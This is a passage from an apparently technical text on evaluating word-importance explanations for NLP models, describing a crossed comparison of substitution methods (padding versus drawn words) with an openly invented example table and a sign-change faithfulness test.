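where s_i is the score of word i and π is the share of words to keep. All explanations then keep the same share on average. This makes the comparison fairer between methods, but the metric still fills every gap with a zero vector, so the bias that Pham and colleagues found can remain.

### A crossed comparison

A fair comparison uses every substitute both to make explanations and to score them:

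1. Choose the substitutes to compare, and keep the model, the texts, the summary rule and the explained output the same for all of them.
2. Make one set of explanations with each substitute.
3. Score every set with every substitute, removing the same number of words each time. If the metric uses drawn words, make new draws, because the explanation may have picked up accidents of the old ones.
4. Score a random ranking with each substitute as well.
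5. Add a test that doesn't depend on a match, such as retraining or a planted rule.
6. Report how far the explanations agree on the ranking of words and how often a word's score changes sign.

Suppose that steps 2 to 4 give these invented figures for comprehensiveness, where higher is better:

| Explanation made with | Scored with padding | Scored with drawn words |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.42 | 0.20 |
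| Drawn words | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Random ranking | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Only figures in the same column are comparable. The padding explanation's score falls from 0.42 to 0.20 between the columns, but the random ranking's score falls too, because padding disturbs this model more than drawn words do. Within each column, the explanation made with that column's substitute scores best, so using only the first column would have led to recommending padding, and using only the second to recommending drawn words.

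A rough calculation separates the advantage of a match from the rest. Let q be the lead of the padding explanation without any such advantage, and let h be the advantage of a match. Padding leads by 0.08 in the first column and trails by 0.06 in the second, so

$$q + h = 0.08, \qquad q - h = -0.06$$

This gives q = 0.01 and h = 0.07. Nearly all the difference comes from the match, and the table gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

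The same calculation for the SST-2 results of Pham and colleagues gives an advantage of 0.032 for a match and a remaining lead of 0.017 for deletion over input marginalization. On e-SNLI, the figures are 0.096 and 0.045. But the calculation assumes that a match gives the same advantage in both columns. Deleting words probably changes the output more than replacing them with likely ones, which would widen every gap in the deletion column. The remaining lead may come from this difference in scale, so it doesn't show that deletion gives better explanations.

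The table would be more informative if one explanation scored higher in both columns. For example, if the drawn-word explanation scored 0.18 instead of 0.26 in the second column, the padding explanation would score higher even on the metric that uses the other explanation's substitute. When the columns disagree, it can also help to score both explanations with a third substitute that neither used, such as hiding words from attention. This could still favour one explanation, since the third substitute may resemble one of the other two more closely, as padding resembled deletion in the experiments on SST-2.

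A metric shouldn't be used to choose between two substitutes unless it can correctly rank explanations whose order is already known. Zheng and colleagues created such a set by adding random errors to good explanations in steps. They found that the usual removal metrics sometimes rated completely random explanations above ones that matched the correct answer. They proposed training a copy of the model on randomly masked text, but, as Basu and Chakraborty object, the resulting scores apply to the copy rather than the original model.

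To measure the agreement in step 6, a program can compute the rank correlation between the two explanations of each text and average it over all texts. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Scores can change sign even when the correlation is high. If drawn words lower every score by 0.05 compared with padding, the ranking stays the same, but a word that scored 0.03 with padding now scores −0.02 and counts as evidence against the prediction.

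Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't detect a change of sign because they use only the ranking of the words. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that can. It removes the word with the largest score in absolute value and checks whether the output moves in the direction that the score's sign implies. Liu and colleagues average their results over deleting the word, hiding it from attention and replacing it with the mask token. In a crossed comparison, it is better to report each substitute separately, since the average hides disagreements between them. A change of sign should count only if both scores are clearly larger than their sampling error. Otherwise, words with scores near zero will change sign by chance and make the substitutes look more different than they are.
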